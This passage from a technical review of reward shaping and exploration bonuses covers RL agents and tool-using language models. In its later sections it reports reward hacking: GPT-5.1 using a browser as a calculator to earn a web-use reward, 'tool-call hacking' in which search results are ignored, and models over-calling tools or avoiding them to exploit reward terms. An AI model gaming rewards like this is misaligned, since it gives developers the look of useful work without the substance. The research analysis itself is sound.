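If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. Without discounting (γ = 1), a step forward earns +1, a step back earns −1, and going back and forth earns 0 in total.

With discounting, the payments along any path still cancel, apart from those at its two ends. Each state in between adds its potential when the agent arrives and subtracts the same discounted amount when it leaves. After N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start). If the agent walks to the goal, Φ(end) is 0. If it goes to and fro forever, γᴺ shrinks to 0. Either way the total is 3:

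| | Walk to the goal | Go to and fro forever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 9.80 | 0 |
| Potential-based reward | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| **Total** | **12.80** | **3.00** |

Ng and colleagues prove that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. They also prove a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the developer knows more about the environment.

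The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state and F to use the same discount factor as the agent. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach a final state where no more reward is available. The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, as Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In his counterexample, an agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped reward is 990 for the first state and only 109.9 for the second. This matters because many developers cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, so almost any state can be the last.

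Most novelty bonuses don't have this form. A count bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere before, and an RND bonus depends on the current weights of a network, so neither is a function of the state alone. They are also never negative, so a loop always adds something to the total. (The same is true of a tool-call reward.)

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the theorem to bonuses of this kind and developed a way to convert them. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the conversion gives the bonus as usual, then subtracts the accumulated total on the last step. Forbes and colleagues tested it in two small grid environments, where it prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training. Discounting makes the amount subtracted larger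 than the bonus. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first of 100 steps requires subtracting 2.7 on the last.

These guarantees concern which policy is best, and an agent may still never find that policy. A potential function speeds up learning most when it is close to the true long-run value of each state, but a developer who already knew those values would have little need for the agent to explore.

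### When a bonus runs out

A fading bonus avoids permanent distortion, but it can fade before the agent has finished exploring. Suppose a room has two long corridors, and the agent starts by exploring the first half of the west corridor. After 10,000 visits to each square there, a count bonus with β = 1 has shrunk to 0.01. By chance, a few attempts go east, where every square is new and earns the full bonus, so training shifts the policy that way. By the time the bonus in the east corridor has also shrunk, the policy no longer produces the long walk west. The second half of the west corridor still offers the full bonus, but the agent would have to cross the first half, where little bonus remains, to collect it.

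Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, use the term detachment for an algorithm losing track of promising places to explore from. A survey, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), explains that the value of a distant area is hard to estimate accurately once the agent stops visiting it. Detachment can end exploration of one region too early without anyone deciding to stop it, even while the bonus is still switched on and its average across the environment remains reasonably high.

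A bonus that runs out does no harm if the agent has nothing left to find. *Curiosity in Hindsight* reports that in a small maze, the RND bonus faded only after the agent had reached every area. In a large environment, the agent has to make use of the bonus while it lasts. Burda and colleagues describe the fading RND bonus as stepping stones to nearby new states. When they ran more copies of the game in parallel but kept the bonus fading at the same rate, the policy had more experience to learn from before the bonus disappeared, and its scores rose.

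Go-Explore, an algorithm by Ecoffet and colleagues, keeps an archive of the states it has reached and how it reached them. It repeatedly picks one, goes back to it and explores from there. It doesn't explore on the way back, which addresses a related problem called derailment, where random actions keep the agent from returning to the edge of the area it has explored. For example, if a route needs 100 exact moves and the agent has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, it completes the route in 0.6% of attempts.

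Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 11,618. In Pitfall, where earlier algorithms had scored nothing under the same rules, it averaged 6,954. In these runs, the algorithm returned to earlier states by reloading saved copies of the game, which is possible only in a simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues also developed a version that returns by following a learned policy.

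The results don't show how much of the gain comes from preventing detachment. In a simulated task where a robot had to put an object on a shelf, an agent with a count bonus found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used in its exploration phase. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute that failure to derailment, because the robot never learned to grasp the object reliably.

### Constraining the bonus with the task reward

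Instead of choosing a weight for the bonus in advance, a developer can let the task reward limit it. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, require a policy trained with the bonus to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained without it. Their algorithm, EIPO, trains both policies together, and the one with the bonus maximises:

**total reward = (1 + α) × task reward + bonus**

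α rises when this policy earns less task reward than the other, which makes the bonus count for less, and falls when it earns more. In a small test environment, the task reward was at the top of a map, and a corridor at the bottom held objects that generated an endless novelty bonus by moving to random positions. The bonus distracted an ordinary RND agent. With EIPO, α fell until the agent found the task reward, then rose as the agent concentrated on collecting it.

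Chen and colleagues then compared algorithms on 61 Atari games. The probability that RND outscored training with no bonus was 49% (95% confidence interval 46% to 52%), so overall the bonus hurt about as often as it helped. EIPO outscored no bonus with a probability of 65% (62% to 67%), and outscored a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule with a probability of 59%. They also tried several fixed weights on a smaller set of games, and none worked consistently. During training, α rose in most games but fell in some. In Carnival, the score jumped late in training as α dropped and the bonus counted for more.

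EIPO's improvement seems to come mainly from removing the harm that the bonus causes. On the games where RND beats no bonus, EIPO's average score was 436 times PPO's, compared with 427 times for the version of RND it builds on. The confidence intervals are so wide that this difference means little. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used a different curiosity bonus. And since nobody knows the highest possible task reward, EIPO uses the reward of its current task-only policy instead. If neither policy has found the better strategy, the constraint can't show that one exists.

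### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

Some developers train one policy to explore and another to maximise only the task reward, using the experience that the first one collects. The second policy never receives the bonus, so the bonus can't directly distort it. However, learning is harder because the second policy has to learn from actions it might not have taken itself. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) handles this by mixing the two policies when collecting experience. It rewards the exploring policy for errors in predicting future task reward, so a noisy television matters only if it affects that reward.

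In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a method with separate policies did no better against PPO than the version of RND it used. On the games where RND helps, the method averaged only 1.5 times PPO's score, while that version of RND averaged 427 times. This is weak evidence against separation in general, because the comparison tested only one adapted method. That method also penalised the exploring policy for moving away from the task policy, which may have held exploration back. Go-Explore separates exploration from learning the task more completely. Its first phase only searches for good action sequences, and its second trains a reliable policy from the best ones.

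### Bonuses that vanish with knowledge

The noisy television exploits the difference between what an agent doesn't know yet and what nobody could predict. An information-gain bonus rewards only the first:

**bonus = uncertainty about the environment before an observation − uncertainty after it**

For a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at first, the first flip has a surprise of 0.69 and an expected information gain of 0.19. After 100 flips, half of them heads, the next flip is just as surprising, but its expected information gain has dropped to about 0.005. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how its environment works. Exact calculations are impractical in large environments, so developers approximate the agent's uncertainty, for example by training several models and measuring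 how much they disagree.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace information gain with learning progress monitoring (LPM), which takes less computation. The bonus is the logarithm of the model's expected prediction error before its latest update, minus the logarithm of its error now. If an update halves the error, the bonus is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the error on a television's images stays the same, the bonus is zero, however large that error is. Hou, An and Du prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, assuming the noise follows a simple bell curve.

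They tested LPM in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley, and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers:

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
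| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Adding noise took the prediction-error bonus from nearly the best coverage of these methods to the worst. LPM covered the most with noise, but two of the others covered more than it did without noise. LPM's lead with noise is uncertain, because each figure averages only five runs and LPM's had a spread of 14.6 percentage points. Results were similar over ten runs in a larger maze. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from past states explored slightly more of the maze than LPM. LPM explored the most with either a flickering wall or an action that triggered random images.

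A bonus that vanishes as the agent learns can still leave it detached from places it has yet to learn about. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's bonus shrank as the agent learned the rooms it could reach, so the agent had to reach a new region while the bonus was low. The bonus spiked when it entered that region, at around 20 million steps.

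## What happens when tool calls are rewarded

For language models with tools, the exploration bonus is usually much cruder than a bonus for novelty or learning progress. The developer gives a fixed reward for each call, so a call that returns nothing new gets the same bonus as one that solves the problem. Such a bonus can still be worthwhile while a model is learning to use a tool.

SPEAR, the training method presented in Qin and colleagues' *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (ICLR 2026), provides evidence of both the benefit and the drawback of rewarding tool calls. Without the bonus for tool calls, the model went back to working in text because its programs crashed, even though the interpreter helped it overall. Before training, the model solved 29.6% of the problems with the interpreter and 13.4% without it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

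Qwen3-32B, a newer model, initially did much worse with the interpreter. It solved 68.5% of the same problems without the interpreter and 31.1% with it, given the same amount of context. After SPEAR training, it solved 81.8% with the interpreter.

The bonus keeps a model practising through this stage, because a valid call earns it even when the answer is wrong. Practice also seems to have changed what the first model used code for. Its early programs mostly did calculations, and after training many of them searched for solutions or checked them. (Another language model sorted the programs by purpose, and its labels agreed with human ones on over 90% of a sample of 50.)

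### What the bonus pays for

SPEAR scores each attempt like this:

**total reward = outcome reward + μ × min(1, 0.1n) + format reward**

Here n is the number of turns with a valid call, the outcome reward is +1 or −1, the format reward is at most 0.1, and μ starts at 1.

If the model succeeds with probability p, its average outcome reward is 2p − 1, so each percentage point of success is worth 0.02. A tool call is worth 0.1, as much as five percentage points. At full weight, going from 2 calls to 10 gains 0.8, which pays for a 40-point fall in the success rate. Leaving out the format reward, which is the same in every row:

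| Calls per attempt | Success rate | Outcome reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 20% | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 30% | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A model that moves from the first row to the last solves half as many problems but receives more reward. As the weight on tool calls decays, extra calls make up for a smaller drop in the solve rate. At half weight, the same eight extra calls make up for a drop of only 20 points.

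The bonus has the most influence on problems that the model can't solve yet. Suppose four attempts all fail, after 0, 2, 4 and 10 calls. Their rewards are −1, −0.8, −0.6 and 0, and subtracting the average of −0.6 gives advantages of −0.4, −0.2, 0 and +0.6. These differences come entirely from the bonus. Early in training this is what the developer wants, since without the bonus all four advantages would be zero. But the attempt with ten calls would get the same advantage whether those calls made progress toward the answer or printed the same line ten times.

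SPEAR can then reinforce such an attempt a second time. It stores attempts with a positive advantage and trains on them again, which Qin and colleagues call self-imitation. The failed ten-call attempt meets the first condition, with an advantage of +0.6. To be reused, it must also score above the median of recent group averages. It scores 0.1 with the format reward, while a typical group with a 20% success rate and three calls per attempt averages −0.2, so the model could imitate a failure. Qin and colleagues limit this by giving self-imitation almost no weight at first, and they acknowledge that competition between the rewards can interfere with the selection of good examples.

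The cap limits the bonus to 1, so calls after the tenth earn nothing. Success is worth 2 more than failure, so a failed attempt never outscores a successful one. However, the cap applies to single attempts, and a policy can still raise its average reward by making more calls while succeeding less often, as in the table. At most, ten extra calls per attempt can offset a 50-point fall in the success rate. In the smaller of the two mathematics set-ups, attempts could not reach the cap because they were limited to eight turns.

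The cap also did not keep attempts from running out of context when Qin and colleagues left the bonus at full weight. Their usual training recipe reduces noise by leaving attempts that exceed the length limit out of the update. If they used that rule in this run, it may have made the problem worse, because training would not have made these unfinished attempts less likely.

### Whether the bonus improves results

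Qin and colleagues measured what each part of SPEAR contributes by first adding self-imitation to an ordinary training algorithm and then adding the decaying bonus. They used two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores through text commands, and in WebShop, it has to find and buy a suitable product. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps.

| Environment | Model size | Algorithm | Success without bonus | Success with bonus |
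|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | GRPO | 77.3% | 88.9% |
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | GiGPO | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| ALFWorld | 7B | GRPO | 90.6% (doubtful) | 85.2% |
| ALFWorld | 7B | GiGPO | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| WebShop | 1.5B | GRPO | 74.2% | 77.5% |
| WebShop | 1.5B | GiGPO | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| WebShop | 7B | GRPO | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| WebShop | 7B | GiGPO | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The bonus seems to have hurt performance in two of the eight comparisons, but one of these results is probably due to a copying error. In the September 2025 preprint, all seven ALFWorld figures for the 7B GRPO model without the bonus are identical to those for the 1.5B GiGPO model, so the apparent loss of 5.4 points shouldn't count as evidence. The clearer case of harm is the 7B GiGPO model, which lost 3.7 points on WebShop.

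Qin and colleagues suggest that this exception may depend on the task and the algorithm. In both environments every search, click or movement is a tool call, so the bonus rewards longer attempts, up to ten steps, and can't be teaching the agent to prefer tools to text. This may help a small model that would otherwise stop too soon and distract a larger one that already shops efficiently, but nobody has tested that explanation.

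The results in mathematics are more consistent. Adding the bonus to self-imitation raised AIME scores by 0.5 to 5 points in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two context lengths and two years of the exam. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is one and a half problems, averaged over 30 attempts at each. Self-imitation alone had slightly lowered the 2024 scores, but adding the bonus raised them above their original level.

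These comparisons support combining a temporary bonus with self-imitation. None of them includes the bonus alone or a bonus at constant weight, and the evidence that a constant bonus does harm comes from one model's training curves.

Qin and colleagues used SPEAR to train 7B and 14B models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Both models kept using the search tool heavily, making about 14 calls per question. The 7B model averaged 40.7 across seven sets of questions, against 38.5 for Search-R1, an earlier method for training search agents. The 14B model averaged 49.3, against a reported 49.1 for Search-R1, but the seven scores behind that 49.1 actually average 47.1, so the gain was probably about 2 points for both models.

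The extra searching helped on some questions and may have hurt on others. On HotpotQA, where a question combines facts from two articles, the 7B model scored 46.9 against Search-R1's 37.0. On Natural Questions, where one look-up is often enough, it scored 35.7 against 39.3. Fourteen calls is a lot even for a question that needs four look-ups, and the bonus didn't directly reward all of them, since it was capped at ten calls per attempt and had fallen to zero by step 200 of 300. Qin and colleagues attribute the high count to the early push to explore. If they are right, the model kept searching heavily after the reward for it had ended. Self-imitation could also be responsible, because it too can rapidly increase the number of turns.

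### Rewarding only the calls that are needed

A developer who knows which calls a task requires can reward only those, but this fails just as badly as rewarding every call if extra calls aren't penalized. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with a large set of tools, such as one that looks up a compound's identifier and another that returns the molecular weight for that identifier. Each question came with a reference list of calls, 3.15 on average.

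The first reward was recall, the share of the reference calls that the model made with the right arguments. A model can maximise recall by making every call it can, and this model made 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats of tools it had already used. In 97% of attempts, it used up its allowance without giving an answer.

The repair was to take precision into account, which is the share of the model's calls that are correct. The usual way to combine precision and recall is the F1 score:

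**F1 = 2 × correct calls / (calls made + calls needed)**

If a question needs three calls and the model makes exactly those, F1 is 1. If it makes 18 calls that include the right three, recall is still 1 but F1 drops to 6/21, or 0.29. Any call with some chance of being right raises expected recall, but it raises expected F1 only if that chance is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.9 should therefore guess only when it is more than 45% sure.

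| Reward | Precision of tool choice | Recall of tool choice | Calls per question | Attempts with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 19.7% | 98.3% | 18.33 | 97% |
| F1 | 94.3% | 90.0% | 3.06 | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the missing penalty caused the problem. Dariani and colleagues ran both versions for 100 steps from the same untrained model, and two other F1 rewards also reduced the number of calls to about three.

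The repaired reward still ignores the final answer, which may matter. When Dariani and colleagues first trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning, its F1 for tool choice rose from 94.75 to 95.93, but its share of right answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. Both rose for the original model. With only 200 test questions, the fall could be due to chance, but Goodharting would also look like this when the proxy score is already nearly perfect.

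Rewarding the answer as well didn't help, because the model had to exactly repeat each value that the reference calls had returned. Only 57% of numerical values matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%, so much of the extra reward was noise.

A precision term also needs a list of correct calls, which means the developer already knows a good way to do the task. A model that finds a different way loses reward, so a precision term is better suited to training a known procedure than to exploration.

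### Budgets and penalties

Penalising extra calls can also go too far, as ScienceOne AI (2026), in *S1-VL*, found with a 32-billion-parameter model that answers scientific questions about images. The model can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image. Its first reward was:

**0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × efficiency**

The efficiency score was highest for zero calls or one call, and lower for more. The consistency score measured whether the reasoning supported the answer and, if the model had cropped the image, whether the crop contained the information it needed. Not cropping was therefore the safe choice, since it avoided the check on the crop without lowering the efficiency score, and the model stopped using tools altogether.

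ScienceOne AI then gave zero calls an efficiency score of 0, halved the weight of efficiency, and used the other 0.1 for a bonus that the model earns by making at least one call. For a correct answer with sound reasoning, the two versions compare like this:

| What the model does | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No tool call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

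The revision removes the reason to avoid tools, but the reward is now higher for a useless crop than for no crop. This encourages cropping even when a question doesn't need it, although ScienceOne AI wanted the model to use tools only when they help. The evidence for the change is also thin. *S1-VL* shows a steadier reward during training after the change and reports that the model no longer gave up tools, but it doesn't compare the accuracy of models trained with the two rewards.

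A budget leaves room for some exploration before the penalty begins. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained models on simulated services such as banking, email and shopping. Part of their reward was recall of the required steps, which encourages the same over-calling as in the chemistry experiment, so they added a penalty:

**penalty = 0.5 × (calls made − B) / B, if the model makes more than B calls**

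The budget B is the number of calls in the reference solution plus half as many again, rounded up. A four-call task has a budget of six. Abdelaziz and colleagues compared this with a flat budget, which allows only the four reference calls, and with no penalty. The model had 4 billion parameters, and the three benchmarks test multi-step tool calls, customer-service conversations and separate tool-use skills:

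| Version | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

On two of the three benchmarks, the flat budget did worse than no penalty. Abdelaziz and colleagues argue that it punishes legitimate information-gathering calls. Two extra calls on a four-call task incur a penalty of 0.25, which a weight of 0.15 reduces to less than 0.04. Even a penalty this small can decide which attempts standard GRPO reinforces when the attempts in a group otherwise score alike, because the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation.

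The slack may not have made the difference. When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with a different language model and kept the reward the same, the BFCL score fell from 29.0 to 22.6, almost as much as with the flat budget. Repeated runs would show how much of either drop was due to chance.

Both budgets depend on a reference solution. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, instead estimate whether a question needs tools from the model's own attempts. In each group of 16, they make at least two attempts without tools. They then multiply each attempt's reward by:

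**d + (1 − d) × exp(−β × extra calls)**

Here d measures difficulty as the share of attempts that failed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Extra calls are those beyond the fewest that any correct attempt needed. Suppose β is 0.5 and a correct attempt makes three extra calls. If 15 of the 16 attempts succeeded, the reward for that attempt falls from 1 to 0.27. If only two succeeded, it falls to 0.90, so the model can still experiment on a hard question and lose little reward.

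With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method reduced the average number of calls on knowledge questions from 2.87 under GRPO to 2.08 and raised the average F1 score from 46.8 to 51.6. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but the average number of calls did not fall (0.96 under GRPO, 0.99 with this method). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Chen, Tang and colleagues also changed how much individual words count in the update.

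The model also didn't clearly learn which questions need a tool. It averaged 1.01 calls per problem on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, and 0.93 on the much harder 2025 AIME. The untrained model had solved 90.2% of the GSM8K problems without any tool. Even when the penalty depended on difficulty, the model kept making about one call per mathematics problem.

### Rewarding use of the result

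A budget for tool calls doesn't prevent pointless calls that fit within it. OpenAI described an example in a post on evaluations built from real users' requests. A training bug had rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of the web, and the model came to use its browser as a calculator. Doing a sum in the browser counts as using the web but retrieves no information from it. Neither a cap nor a small budget would have stopped this, since one such call is enough to earn the reward.

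In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem called tool-call hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by making well-formed calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They expect it mainly with search tools. When a program fails, the error is usually visible, but a model can run a search, ignore the results and answer from memory.

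Their main example is DeepResearcher, an earlier research agent whose reward scores only format and the answer, with no bonus for tool calls. When Ma and colleagues retrained it with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages it finds. As graded by a language model, the retrained version also answered fewer questions correctly than the version with fewer tools on five of seven question sets. Rewarding whatever worked early on can therefore produce mechanical tool use even without a bonus for tool calls, because the model keeps repeating the first tool that brought success.

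Heavy use of one tool doesn't prove that the model ignores the results, since search summaries may contain the answer. Ma and colleagues tested more directly whether it ignores them by replacing a tool's entire output with the word "content". In the example they give, DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found what it was looking for. They say it often did so but don't give a rate.

Their remedy is to reward the link between evidence and answer. After each call, the model has to state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the passages it relied on. The reward averages three parts:

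- A citation score of +1 if the statement is well formed and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise.
- A sensitivity score, which tests whether the model's judgement depends on the text. The training program replaces the cited passages with unrelated ones and measures how far the model's probability of calling them helpful falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.88 earns almost nothing. If the model had called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise instead.
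- An answer score, which at first depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer and later mostly on whether the answer is correct.

The sensitivity score is the hardest to earn mechanically, because a model can't react to a swapped passage without reading it, whereas it can learn to attach valid identifiers to everything.

On average over the seven question sets, the judge marked 67.4% of this agent's answers correct, against 60.2% for DeepResearcher with the same web tools. Part of the training reward also came from a language-model judge, so the agent may have learned to give answers that such a judge accepts even when they are wrong. On a simpler measure, word overlap with the correct answer, the averages were 57.2 and 52.6, which suggests that a good part of the gain is real. On biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered the new agent's score by 1.7 points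 and DeepResearcher's by 7.1.

The new agent's other advantage was that Ma and colleagues trained it on examples written by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning. Those examples may have given reinforcement learning a better start, but they can't explain the result alone, because a version trained only on them did much worse (45.5% on HotpotQA, against 67.2% for the full agent). When Ma and colleagues removed the part of the reward that checks whether evidence supports the answer, training became unstable and often collapsed. Testing two steps per attempt for sensitivity instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result.

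Even the sensitivity score measures something slightly different from whether the model uses a passage to answer. It tests whether the model's verdict on a passage changes when the passage does, and a model could read carefully enough to give the right verdict but still answer from memory. The check on the final answer makes this harder, but it relies on another language model to judge whether the evidence supports the answer, and that model's score is also a proxy.

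## What success rates and tool-call counts reveal about exploration

Success rates and tool-call counts are easily mistaken for measures of exploration. A policy needs occasional successes to learn from, but a success rate doesn't show how many different problems the policy can solve at least occasionally.

### One attempt and many attempts

Suppose two policies face the same 100 problems. Policy A solves each problem with probability 0.4. Policy B solves each of 60 problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the other 40.

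| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once by A | Solved at least once by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 54% |
| 2 | 64% | 59% |
| 4 | 87% | 60% |
| 8 | 98% | 60% |

B has the higher success rate on a single attempt, but A is ahead from the second attempt onwards. A policy that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. For A, that chance is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%, after eight attempts, while B stays at 60% however many attempts it gets.

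A also has more to learn from. With eight attempts per problem, on average about 98 of A's 100 groups contain the mix of right and wrong answers that GRPO needs. Only 34 of B's do, because 40 are all wrong and 26 are all right. A developer who ended exploration once the success rate reached 50% would stop B and let A continue.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k. If c of them are right, they calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would include a right one:

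**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two right answers in 16 attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%.

A high pass@k can also mislead, because lucky guesses count. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 256 random guesses on each problem would get about 23% of the problems right at least once.

### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

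Training with outcome rewards may turn a policy like A into one more like B. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both were given 128 attempts per problem. In another run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

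Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, without teaching it new ways to reason. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't solve. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that check covered only two problems. The trained model's less varied output explained only part of its lower pass@k. When the researchers made its output as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

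In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that pass@k counts right answers that base models reach by faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. On this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

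They also prove that GRPO reinforces correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer, as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose 30% of attempts reason correctly and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest get it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.41, so before any scaling, correct reasoning has an expected advantage of +0.49 and faulty reasoning has one of −0.21. The proof assumes large groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't apply to problems the model never solves.

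Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole reversal. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems each model solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also saw the same reversal in programming, where a model can hardly pass a full set of tests by guessing.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses outcome rewards that software can check, may teach a model to solve some new problems while making it lose the ability to solve others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability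 to solve a larger number. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the average success rate on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A developer who watched only the success rate would have missed this decline.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to repeated training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success probability is 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256, and it still makes the policy less varied. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which standard GRPO can't learn from, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks.

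Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains why training can make rare solutions rarer. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and so do nothing to reinforce the solution. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same network and can make the solution less likely. In three training runs, the average success rate rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. Zhou reports much heavier losses on rarely solved problems, but the counts conflict, with about 654 lost among those problems and only 201 lost overall. The explanation is plausible, but these figures don't establish how large the effect is.

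What reinforcement learning improves also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it mainly raised single-attempt accuracy when the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. When training started directly from an earlier checkpoint, both single-attempt accuracy and pass@32 rose. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. When the models were also shown a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of their ability in each of three rounds, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models. This supports the view that ordinary training often fails to find missing strategies, and shows that a few examples can supply them.

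The dispute remains open. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally, but Wen and colleagues cite a team that found gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024. Most of the experiments here used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what much longer training does for larger models.

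### When an agent can use tools

Tools could change the result because they give a model information that it couldn't produce by trying again on its own. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. They then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt:

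| Questions (100 of each) | Solved before training | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved only 73. But a gain of five questions against a loss of one could easily be chance, and the evidence is moderately strong only if both kinds of search question are combined (ten gained, two lost). The mathematics result does little to settle the earlier dispute, because the training included no mathematics.

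Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, found that pass@32 and average accuracy rose together when they trained models to solve problems with a code interpreter. With their best recipe, a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 33.2% to 70.9% on the 2024 AIME and from 29.8% to 68.1% on the 2025 exam. A more standard version of GRPO improved accuracy less and showed the usual trade-off between average accuracy and pass@k. Yu and colleagues think it restricted each policy update too tightly. All their recipes gave a reward of 0.1 per tool call, so the bonus alone didn't prevent the trade-off.

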